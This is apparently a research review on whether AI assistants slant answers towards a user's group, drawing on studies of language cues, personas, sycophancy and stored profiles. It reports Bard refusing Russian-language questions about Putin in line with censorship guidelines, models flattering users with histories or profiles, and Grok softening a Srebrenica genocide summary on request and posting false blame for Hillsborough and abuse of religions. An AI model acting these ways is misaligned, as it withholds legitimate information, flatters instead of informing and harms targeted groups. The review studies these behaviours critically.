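If the texts are responsible, only the language should matter. If the model infers the user's side from the language, stating that the user is on the other side should override that inference. The results could show both effects. Researchers could also invent a strike and give the model all the facts in the prompt. Any remaining language gap could not come from reports of that strike in the training data, although words in each language might still have different associations.

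Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025), in *BIPOLAR*, came close to this design for the war between Russia and Ukraine. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and three other models to rate the sentiment of matching statements about the two countries from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). On average, all five rated the statements about Ukraine more positively, which is a fixed lean. The researchers report further bias when prompts were in Russian or Ukrainian, and when English prompts suggested the perspective of a Russian or Ukrainian citizen. But they varied citizenship only in English, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user writes in one country's language but is a citizen of the other. Rating the sentiment of a single sentence is also quite different from judging who is to blame.

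*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) covers combinations of language and nationality, but in surveys of moral and cultural values rather than conflicts, and it assigns the nationality to the model instead of the user. No published experiment seems to combine language and nationality cues for users on opposite sides of a war.

The language of a prompt cannot show which side the user belongs to when both sides speak the same language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both Turkish and Greek for questions about the disputed Aegean islands, but only one local language, Arabic, for the blockade of Qatar, because all the countries involved speak it. In such disputes, researchers have to state the user's group or suggest it in some other way.

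### Refusals about Putin

Some assistants have refused a question in one language and answered it in another. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (the predecessor of Gemini) answered political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when the information was available through Google Search. According to leaked data from the Russian technology company Yandex, the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines, and Bard's refusals largely matched them.

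The study examined the safeguards that companies add to their chatbots, and a rule that applies in one language and not in others is a plausible cause of these refusals. A shortage of Russian texts about Putin can't explain them. People who ask about Putin in Russian include his supporters, his opponents and many Ukrainians. Bard withheld the information from all of them, so the refusals didn't take the user's side, and if they helped anyone, they helped the Russian government.

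*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a smaller audit, which put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six chatbots, including whether the massacre in Bucha had been staged. Euronews (2026) reports that Alice, Yandex's chatbot, refused to answer questions in English. Seven questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but a tester who wrote only in English would have missed both Bard's refusals and what Alice tells Russian speakers.

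### Religious and ethnic rivalries

No published experiment appears to have put the same dispute to an assistant on behalf of a Hindu and a Muslim, a Sunni and a Shia, a Northern Irish unionist and a nationalist, or members of two castes, so nobody knows whether assistants take their user's side in these rivalries.

The closest evidence on an ethnic conflict is the 33% gap between death tolls given in Turkish and in Kurdish, which probably reflects the available texts more than the user. *Poli-Bias* includes several rivalries with an ethnic or religious side, including India and Pakistan, Serbia and Kosovo, and Armenia and Azerbaijan, but it reports each model's nationality index only across all 16 rivalries. Separate figures for each rivalry would be very uncertain anyway, because each model has only 16 comparisons per rivalry. Nationality is also a crude substitute for religion, since India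 has a very large Muslim minority.

Some studies vary the user's identity but don't ask about conflicts between groups. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) uses requests in which only the user's religion changes between Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Jewish. In one, the user wants a polite message asking an organiser to restore a lost time slot. The wording is close to what a test that swaps the user's identity would need, but the requests shown concern everyday matters such as noticeboards and job applications, and none involves a rival community. An assistant could treat all four users equally on these requests and still take sides over a riot or a disputed holy site.

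Other studies include relevant groups, but as characters rather than users. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios with characters from 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026) asks models to invent Israeli and Palestinian characters. Both examine how models portray these groups, and that portrayal may be the same whoever the user is.

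*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) includes a case closer to a dispute between communities. A user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys in 1995. The user wanted the opening to drop the genocide framing and the summary to present the matter as an open question. Grok complied, retitling the summary "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moving the word "genocide" to a later section, as one perspective among others. Across all the models in the study, this kind of pressure in the request was the most common trigger for failures.

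The user in the excerpted exchange doesn't claim to be a Serb or a Bosniak, so Grok may simply have followed the instruction. To test for side-taking, researchers could remove the pressure and ask for the same summary on behalf of a Serb, a Bosniak and someone who mentions neither group. They could then compare how early each summary uses the word "genocide", whether it names the perpetrators, and how it describes Serbs and Bosniaks today.

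## Experiments that give the model a group identity

The prompt "You are a Serb" assigns the model a persona, whereas "I'm a Serb" describes the user who will read the answer. If a model given that persona writes harshly about Bosniaks, it may only be playing the part, as it might when a novelist asks for a nationalist character's speech.

Assigning a model a persona shows which group attitudes it can produce. This matters for side-taking because an assistant could hardly please partisans by disparaging their opponents unless it had learned in training how partisans talk about each other. But a model may express contempt when instructed to, yet never do so with a user who merely mentions a party. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a persona prompt as an experimental condition, not as evidence that a model has a stable political identity.

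Prompts that give the model an identity and prompts that describe the user's may work differently, even though they produced similar shifts in *GermanPartiesQA*. In tests by Fu and colleagues, giving the model a persona hardly changed how far the user shifted its answers.

### "We are" and "They are"

The largest of these experiments names no group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models write 2,000 sentences each, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers compared the odds that a "We are" sentence was positive with the odds for a "They are" sentence, and the odds that a "They are" sentence was negative with the odds for a "We are" sentence. They adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

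Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". For example, if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, a ratio of 1.93 would mean about 45% of its "We are" sentences were positive. Only four models showed no favouritism towards "we", and six showed no hostility towards "they".

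The models probably learned this from ordinary web text. In four collections of human writing that developers use for training, the ratios were 1.68 and 1.69, and most models did not differ significantly from the human average. Some of the pattern may have little to do with rival groups, because organisations often write "We are" when promoting themselves. One model, for example, continued the phrase with "a group of talented young people". But differences in topic don't explain the whole pattern. After the researchers controlled for topic in 51 of the models, 44 still favoured "we" and 37 were still harsher on "they".

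Most chat models can't complete a bare fragment. GPT-4, for example, typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. Hu and colleagues therefore gave these models a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence with the required opening. The ratios were mostly below 2 and were not significant for several models. But the change of prompt could have caused part of the drop, since one Google model showed neither bias with the bare fragment but more of both with the longer instruction.

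A cleaner comparison uses nine pairs of similar-sized models, one in each pair without instruction training and one with it. Across all nine pairs, the trained versions were significantly less hostile to "they" but no less favourable to "we". Much of the reduction in hostility came from the BLOOM family, where all four trained versions were less hostile. In two of the other five pairs, the trained version was more hostile. These trained models, too, learned from worked examples rather than from raters' preferences.

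Partisan text had a much larger effect. Hu and colleagues further trained three families of small models on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The ratio for favouring "we" rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for hostility to "they" from 1.82 to 6.50. One model trained on Republican tweets continued "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". When the researchers removed positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" from the training text, GPT-2's biases stayed at or below their original level. A model's hostility to an unnamed out-group therefore depends heavily on the text it was most recently trained on.

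Hu and colleagues also searched two public collections of real conversations for sentences with the same openings. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models.

| Who wrote the sentences | Odds ratio for a positive "We are" | Odds ratio for a negative "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| Users, in WildChat | 2.17 | 2.20 |
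| Models, in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Users, in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.55 | 3.08 |

The models in both collections were less hostile to "they" than their users were. The pattern persists in deployed chatbots, at least those of 2023 and early 2024, but it isn't evidence of side-taking, because an assistant that drafts a company's announcement will write "We are delighted" on the company's behalf. The analysis doesn't identify the user's group, or check whether "they" refers to that group's rivals or to something else, such as a brand of batteries. Hu and colleagues did try named groups, with openings such as "As women, we are", and got similar ratios, but only on the smallest version of GPT-2.

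Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for the source of the asymmetry inside two versions of GPT-2 and two small Llama models. They traced which internal connections most affected the emotional tone of the next word. The connections behind positive words for "us" only partly overlapped with those behind negative words for "them". Disrupting the most important connections reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones, but it also damaged the models' grammar, common-sense reasoning and general ability to predict text. Prama and colleagues add that the asymmetry in the output does not imply that a model has a social identity.

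### Rejecting a group's values

Prompts that mention only an unnamed "they" don't show how a model treats a specific rival. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) assigned models a side and measured how their attitudes to both sides changed. It tested GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all long obsolete. In English, French and German, the researchers told each model that it was a person who valued individualism far more than other people do. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they gave it a collectivist persona. The model rated its agreement with 17 statements about individualist or collectivist values from 1 to 9, and the researchers repeated each question 100 times with and without the persona.

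GPT-3.5's agreement with the persona's own values rose by 1.15 points on average, while its agreement with the opposing values fell by 3.96. The fall was also larger than the rise for Gemini (5.2 times as large) and Llama 2 (1.8 times as large). The researchers conclude that the models reject the out-group more strongly than they embrace the in-group.

The scale accounts for much of this difference. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 already agreed with both sets of values at about 7.5 out of 9, so its ratings could rise by only about 1.5 points but fall by about 6.5.

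A follow-up on GPT-4o helps check this explanation because the model's starting positions were different. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o that it was a Republican or a Democrat and asked it to rate six conservative and six liberal statements from −3 to 3. The table compares each average shift with how far the rating could have moved before reaching the end of the scale.

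| Model and persona | Shift towards own side's values | Share of available room | Shift away from other side's values | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, cultural personas | 1.15 | 75% | 3.96 | 61% |
| GPT-4o as a Republican | 2.43 | 54% | 2.97 | 55% |
| GPT-4o as a Democrat | 0.41 | 72% | 1.02 | 69% |

By this measure, the models moved about as far towards their own side as away from the other, except GPT-3.5, which moved further towards its own. These results don't support the idea that models reject the out-group more readily than they favour the in-group.

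The prompts also supplied some of the opinions. The Republican persona, for instance, believed that "the government should provide fewer services". When the prompt gave only the party label, GPT-4o's answers changed in the same direction but by much less.

Like policy scores, these ratings of values don't measure hostility to a group's members. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) comes closer to measuring attitudes towards people. In this study, a model with a racial or national persona reads about someone's experience and predicts how strongly that person felt. A model playing a white person predicted more sadness for a white character than for a Black character in the identical story. Such a gap would matter in an assistant that helps users understand each other, but the study gave the group identity to the model rather than the user, so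 it doesn't show whether a white user would get the same biased predictions.

### Partisans who read a balanced briefing

More recent models have shown hostility to a rival party when playing partisans. Wali and Tayyab (2026) studied how that hostility changes after the partisan character reads arguments from both sides in *Before You Poll with LLMs*. They compared five models with 526 American voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 event where people from across the political spectrum discussed policy.

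For each voter, the researchers wrote a persona with the same 13 characteristics, including party, age, race and income. The model answered a set of questions as that person, then answered them again with a balanced policy briefing in the prompt and without seeing its earlier answers. For five questions, the model rated from 0 to 10 how well statements such as "They just don't know enough" described "those people", meaning supporters of the other party.

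The table shows the average change after the briefing. Four of the five statements are critical, so a positive number mostly means a harsher view. For two models, the researchers also replaced "those people" with the name of the other party or of the persona's own party, and left out independents.

| Who answered | "Those people" | Other party named | Own party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | not tested | not tested |
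| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.34 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | not tested | not tested |

Real voters became slightly less critical of the other side, while GPT-5.1's characters became more critical. The characters' increase appeared among Democrats (+0.37), Republicans (+0.41) and independents (+0.69), so it was not a bias against one party. Wali and Tayyab call the behaviour "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona and neglects the information in the briefing. In their view, GPT-5.1 follows a stereotype of partisans as hostile to opponents, and Gemini follows one of partisans as favouring their own party.

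The evidence is considerably better for GPT-5.1 than for Gemini. GPT-5.1 became harsher on the other party and gentler on its own, as a stereotypical partisan would. Gemini, by contrast, agreed more with the mostly critical statements when they were about the persona's own party, which should mean less favouritism. The rise could have come from the one favourable statement, that the people in question "have good reasons" for their views, but the average alone isn't enough to tell whether it did.

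That favourable statement also distorts the comparison with humans. Voters' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points after the event, and the average counts this as increased hostility. Reversing the sign of the statement's score changes the human result from −0.21 to −0.62. GPT-5.1 stays at about +0.5, so it still moves in the opposite direction from the voters. Gemini's −1.36 becomes −1.31, which is about twice the human change instead of more than six times.

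In GPT-5.1, hostility rose most among independents, who have no obvious opposing party. The stereotype explanation does not easily account for this. The phrase "those people" may not have referred to a clear group. Naming the party reduced Gemini's shift among Democrats and Republicans from about −1.5 to −0.34.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points in both models. These articles have nothing to do with the other party, so simply adding text to the prompt affects the answers. Compared with this control, the policy briefing made GPT-5.1's characters 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini's 0.61 points less hostile. Political content seems to make GPT-5.1's characters more hostile, but irrelevant text changed the answers enough that all the figures call for caution.

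Besides reading a briefing, the human participants also talked in moderated small groups and questioned experts. Meeting opponents may have softened their views more than the written arguments did. GPT-5.1's average increase in hostility fell from 0.50 to 0.17 when the researchers showed it comments from other simulated participants.

In all the main tests, the model had to reply with a single number, and GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning switched off. An assistant can help a real Republican without imitating one, but to tailor an answer to a party label, it must draw on what it associates with that party's supporters. GPT-5.1's associations led it to predict the wrong reaction to balanced information. An assistant that wrote hostile answers because it expected its users to want them would misjudge many of those users. Nobody has yet tested whether any assistant does this.

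### Training a model on one group's opinions

A developer can also train a group's opinions into a model instead of giving it a persona. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined whether this training makes a model more sycophantic in general. They used three methods to adapt four small models, of at most 8 billion parameters, to each of 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. This produced 156 adapted models.

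Two of the methods changed the model itself. For each Pew survey question, the researchers generated replies arguing for the group's most common answer and replies arguing for other answers. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the replies arguing for the most common answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to favour them over the others. The third method only added a note to the prompt, such as "Political leaning: Republican". The note described the user, so it was an ordinary identity cue and not a persona assigned to the model.

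DPO changed opinions the most. Averaged over the four models, the share of questions on which the model preferred the Democrats' most common answer rose from 40% to 53% after training on Democrats' answers. The corresponding share for Republicans rose from 35% to 42%.

The researchers then measured sycophancy with factual questions and with Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. None of these inputs stated the user's group, and human checkers could infer the author's politics from only 1 of 120 posts. The table shows whether the effect of DPO on each measure differed between target groups by more than chance would explain.

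| Measure | Did the effect depend on the group? |
|---|---|
| How warmly the reply affirms the author of a post | Yes |
| How fully it accepts the author's account | No |
| How much it hedges | No |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one | No |
| Overall change in accuracy when the user states any belief | No |
| Correct answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Yes |
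| Net accuracy lost after the same challenge | Yes |

Models trained on Democrats' answers were more affirming than those trained on Republicans' answers, by 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. But they abandoned a correct answer less often when challenged, on 10% of questions compared with 13%. So neither party's opinions made the models more sycophantic on every measure. A single overall score would have hidden much of this, because increases on some measures cancelled decreases on others.

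Some of the difference in warmth probably reflects values. In one post, a man had left work for five hours because his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A Democrat-trained model defended him and criticised the employer, while its Republican-trained counterpart stressed workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. The models may have been applying a group's views about work to the man's case rather than flattering him.

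Supervised fine-tuning had a more uniform effect. It reduced hedging by more than a point on the five-point scale in all 52 models trained that way, whatever the group, probably because the researchers had asked for training replies that took a clear stand. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so random differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps between groups.

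Because the posts didn't reveal the author's party, these results can't show whether a Democrat-trained assistant treats Democrats better than Republicans. The user note is more relevant to ordinary assistants, which may load a similar line from a stored profile. It barely changed the models' opinions. Averaged over all 13 groups, the match with the group's most common answers rose from 40% to 41%, compared with 47% after DPO. Törnberg and Schimmel got a far stronger response from much larger models when the user announced a party and asked for the model's view. But the note changed the sycophancy scores about as much as DPO did. A profile can therefore affect how a model handles a user's mistakes and conflicts even when the model's stated opinions hardly change, and a test of those opinions alone would miss this effect.

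## Evidence from real conversations and public incidents

In the experiments so far, researchers described the user to the model in labels, biographies and profile notes they wrote themselves. Real users mostly want help with coursework, emails and recipes, and if they reveal their politics, it is usually by accident. An assistant that changes its answers for a user who says they are a Republican may not change them for a Republican who has spent two weeks asking about statistics homework.

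### Two weeks of students' conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversation histories from 38 American college students. For about two weeks, the students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. They sent an average of 90 messages each, with a range of 14 to 277. Seventeen described themselves as liberal, 10 as moderate and 11 as conservative.

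The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as abortion, immigration and taxes. For each subject, one of the models wrote two explanations, one with the student's whole conversation history in its input and one without it. The student read both in random order and rated how similar each was to their own political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). Most studies of party labels use an AI judge or survey data for this step instead of ratings from the users themselves.

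Adding the history made no significant difference when the model could not infer the student's politics. The estimated change was 0.18 points for Claude (p = 0.44) and −0.04 points for GPT-4.1 Mini (p = 0.78).

Jain and colleagues asked each model to guess the student's political views from the history, to find out how much it had inferred. The student graded the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Claude guessed accurately for 45% of students and GPT-4.1 Mini for 71%. Each extra point of accuracy went with an explanation 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini.

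This fits the idea that an assistant can mirror a user's views only if it can tell what they are. But the result may have another explanation, because the regression adjusts for the student's gender and whether the student was liberal, but not for how the same student rated explanations written without their history. Students who rate everything generously would therefore strengthen the apparent effect even if the history had changed nothing. So would students whose views already match the model's usual answers, if models also guess such views more easily. Checking whether the gap between each student's ratings with and without the history, for the same subject, widens as the guess becomes more accurate would remove both problems.

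Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences are due to chance, because "explain one policy" has many good answers. Given the same input, a model might propose a carbon tax in one run and solar subsidies in the next. If the students had also rated pairs of explanations that both lacked a history, the researchers could have measured how often ratings differ by chance.

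The effects may be small partly because the histories contained little politics. Both models declined to guess students' politics far more often than their personality. GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings also had less room to rise, since its explanations already averaged 3.22 out of 4 without any history, compared with 2.64 for Claude's. The ratings concern policy, not how the models portray the other side.

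### Flattery that ignores the user's group

The same histories had much larger effects on personal advice. Jain and colleagues adapted ten posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used, choosing ones where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. Each adapted post ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They used GPT-4o to count how often a model's reply did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

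Five models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The table shows the share of uncritical replies with no history and how many percentage points that share changed when the researchers added the conversations or the profile.

| Model | No history | Student's conversations added | Memory profile added |
|---|---|---|---|
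| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain why it usually had more effect than the full conversations it summarised. Llama's figure for conversations leaves out 38% of the students' histories because those histories made the model produce gibberish.

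Very little of this looks like side-taking. The student's politics, the student's gender and the accuracy of the model's guess about their personality made no significant difference. Even unrelated conversations with no information about the student raised the share of uncritical replies, by 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. If an assistant excuses everyone more readily when it has a longer input or a profile, it is flattering Democrats and Republicans alike. Unlike synthetic tests of stored profiles, the study also can't identify which remembered details mattered, because the students' histories differed in many ways.

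### Partisan language in unscripted chats

Jain and colleagues used real histories but still chose the political questions. Researchers need records of ordinary conversations to see what happens when users bring up politics themselves.

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) began with a controlled audit. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate five kinds of American, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, in conversations with ChatGPT about immigration, vaccines and elections. Each character spoke in three tones, and the researchers ran every combination 100 times. They also repeated the main analysis with Grok.

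Besides revealing which side they were on, these characters had instructions to defend a list of opinions and try to persuade the chatbot. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that the chatbot now agreed, and with another if it gave up. A chatbot that comes to agree with such a user may be reacting to the user's group, the stated opinions or several rounds of argument, and the audit changes all of these together. Timoneda's scripted conversations have a similar problem, but the audit adds the complication that the user argues back.

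The audit found that chatbots adopted the framing of partisan users, so Bisbee and colleagues tested for the same pattern in WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Hu and colleagues searched for sentences about "we" and "they". For example, if a user asks why the government lets "illegal aliens" live off taxpayers, a chatbot adopts the user's framing when it repeats the phrase and takes the claim for granted, but not when it says "undocumented immigrants" and asks whether the claim is true.

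Bisbee and colleagues raise two concerns about evidence of this kind. First, people choose whether to discuss politics with a chatbot, and those who do may be more partisan than other users or may be trying to provoke it, so their experience may not be typical. Second, if conservatives mostly ask about immigration and liberals mostly ask about abortion, a difference between the replies they get could come from the subject rather than the user's politics.

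The other concern is that the chatbot may have little information about the user beyond the wording of one question. Conversations in WildChat average only 2.5 turns per user, according to Jain and colleagues. A student who pastes in a partisan headline for an essay enters the same words as someone who believes it.

Even if assistants in WildChat adopted their users' framing very often, this would show only that loaded questions tend to get loaded answers, which the tests of political vocabulary in *Framing the Narrative* also suggest. To attribute the slant to the user's group, researchers would need to change that group in real messages and compare the answers.

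### Changing the name on real requests

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) applies this kind of swap to names. Users often give ChatGPT their names, for example when they ask for help with an email they will sign. The researchers generated answers to the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. They then used GPT-4o to compare the answers, without giving it the names, and to assess whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. They also used it to analyse patterns across millions of real requests, and received only the overall trends to protect users' privacy.

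Answers were equally accurate whatever gender, race or ethnicity the user's name suggested. GPT-4o, which was used to rate the answers, flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models in some subject areas. Requests to write a story produced them most often. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity, so the low rate of racial stereotypes is less certain.

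OpenAI's study is reassuring about stereotypes about the user, but it did not measure whether answers take the user's side. If Oleksandr and Sergei each ask who is to blame for a missile strike, each could get an answer that favours the country his name suggests, without either answer containing a stereotype about Ukrainians or Russians.

OpenAI's study was also limited because the names represented only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Black, Asian, Hispanic and White), and the requests were mainly in English. OpenAI did not vary the user's party, religion or football club.

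An average over all requests can also hide a problem that affects only a few of them. If 1 in 200 requests concerned a dispute between groups, and ChatGPT slanted a fifth of those answers towards the user, the slanted answers would make up 0.1% of all its answers. A company could easily miss them unless it examined disputes separately.

The name study's method would suit this subject well. OpenAI could take real questions about wars, elections and sports matches, change the user's nationality, party or club, and score how each answer treats both groups. OpenAI has shared the study's system messages so that outside researchers can run similar experiments, and they could start with public collections of conversations such as WildChat.

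### Grok's posts about football clubs and religions

Most conversations with assistants are private, but xAI's Grok also replies in public on the social network X. In early March 2026, users there began asking it for unrestrained, "vulgar" comments, and some of the replies became national news in Britain.

Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* describes several Grok posts. One falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died. Police had also blamed the supporters at first, but inquests in 2016 found that the victims were unlawfully killed. Other replies contained vulgar comments about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. Grok also posted about the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota in 2025. Sky News found further replies that attacked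 Islam and Hinduism with profanities and racist language.

Sports Illustrated reports that anonymous users asked for the posts about Liverpool and Manchester United with the explicit aim of offending the clubs' fans. Both clubs complained to X. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said that the Online Safety Act requires chatbots that let users share content to prevent illegal hatred and abuse. In *Grok*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Narayan (2026) explained that Ofcom, the communications regulator, makes the decisions about enforcing that law against X.

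Wifredo Fernández, X's head of government affairs for the Americas, accepted before MPs on 9 March that some of the responses were unacceptable, and said that X had acted against the posts and that its engineers were investigating (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). X deleted the posts Sky News had flagged. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports that others were still visible that day.

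Grok also generated replies to people who complained. According to one, the post about Liverpool fans was not hate speech under British law because the law doesn't protect football supporters. Another described the post as "an AI's prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request". That description may well be correct, but a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence. The legal argument doesn't explain much either, since Grok also generated abuse of two religions, and the law does protect people from religious hatred.

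### A matching request from the rival side

These posts show that Grok would write abuse about a group when a user asked for it. They provide very little evidence about whether Grok takes its user's side, because the users' own groups are unknown. Grok insulted both Liverpool and Manchester United, who are fierce rivals, but it is not known which clubs the users supported. The reports also don't identify the religion of the users who asked for the posts about Islam and Hinduism. Similarly, the group of the user who insisted that Grok rewrite its Srebrenica summary is unknown.

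In one case we can see which side the user is on. Sky News reports that an account with Celtic branding asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers, Celtic's rivals in Glasgow, and told it not to hold back. Grok's reply blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at the club's Ibrox stadium. Grok may have taken the Celtic supporter's side, but at least two other explanations predict the same reply. The table shows what each explanation predicts for two further requests, neither of which appears in the news reports.

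| Explanation | Celtic account asks for abuse of Rangers | Rangers account asks for abuse of Celtic | Rangers account asks for abuse of Rangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok complies with any such request | Abuse | Abuse | Abuse |
| Grok sides with the user | Abuse | Abuse | A refusal or a milder post |
| Grok has its own lean against Rangers | Abuse | A refusal or a milder post | Abuse |

The request from a Rangers account about Celtic would reveal any bias of Grok's own toward one club. If Grok insulted Rangers freely but not Celtic, it would have a fixed bias toward Celtic. If it insulted both clubs equally, such a bias would be unlikely, but Grok could still be either siding with the user or simply doing what it was asked. To tell these apart, the target has to stay the same while the user changes, so the table includes a Rangers supporter who asks for abuse of their own club. A user who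 mentions no club could serve as the neutral control.

The most natural reading of the March posts is that Grok simply did what it was asked, because this explains the posts about both the football clubs and the religions without assuming that Grok inferred anything about the people asking. It is also unclear whether the model's input included the Celtic branding.

A fair test would need closely matched requests. The Ibrox disaster is part of Rangers' history, so a Rangers supporter could not ask for the same post about Celtic. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking for general mockery of each club, or by describing the same invented accident at both grounds. They would also have to send the requests at about the same time. Sky News saw some requests for "vulgar" comments go unanswered, possibly because of a new restriction on certain words. If a Celtic supporter asked before such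 a change and a Rangers supporter asked after it, the difference in replies could look like favouritism.

News coverage can't supply these comparisons. People screenshot and complain about shocking replies but ignore polite refusals, so the reports don't show how often Grok complied or whether it refused one club's supporters more than another's. They also don't show that Grok is worse than its competitors, because the same request made to an assistant in a private conversation usually leaves no public record.

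## How training and stored profiles produce side-taking, and what reduces it

The usual explanation of side-taking is that a model infers the user's group, predicts what that group believes, and shifts its answer towards those beliefs because its training rewarded agreement. Suppose a Reds supporter writes "we were robbed" and asks who started the fighting. Under this explanation, the model infers that the user supports the Reds, predicts that Reds supporters blame the Blues, and blames the Blues too because it learned in training that people prefer answers they agree with. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and a simpler explanation accounts for some of the same results.

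### Inferring the group and its beliefs

Researchers look for the inference inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute of the user from the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to predict the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of users talking to Llama-2-Chat-13B, a now-obsolete chat model. To change what the probes detected, the researchers added Nθ to the model's internal state x, where θ is the direction a probe associates with a group, such as older adults, and N sets the strength of the change.

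The probes scored between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports the same range for a classifier given only the words of the conversations. A high probe score may therefore show only that the model's internal state contains information about the user's wording, not that the model has formed a representation of the user.

Altering a model's internal state is a stronger test, because the text stays the same. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers shifted models' internal states towards the user's stated demographic group, and larger shifts made the answers reflect that group more. So a model's representation of the user can affect what it writes. However, these experiments covered demographic groups, not parties, nations or clubs.

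The evidence on politics comes from models' behaviour. When users in Timoneda's audit asked for a guess at their politics, all six systems put the five levels of opinion in the right order on abortion, Catalonia and climate change, and each step between levels moved the guess by 0.5 to 2.5 points out of 10. Yet only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's inferred politics. The other systems could infer users' politics when asked, but either didn't do so unprompted or didn't act on the inference.

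Ordinary conversations give a model less information about the user. In one example from Jain and colleagues, a model guessed that a student's politics were "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making", a description that would fit almost anyone.

Models also seem to have learned roughly what each group believes. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the size and direction of the shift closely followed the group's position on the left–right spectrum, although the descriptions supplied some of the opinions. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, models predicted that Democrats and Republicans wanted to hear different things. None of these studies connects the steps by altering a model's internal representation of the user's party and then measuring its answer to a political question.

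### Do raters reward agreement?

The claim that training rewards agreement rests largely on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. As Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the 2023 study also found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, and that the models developers train to predict people's choices often scored such answers higher.

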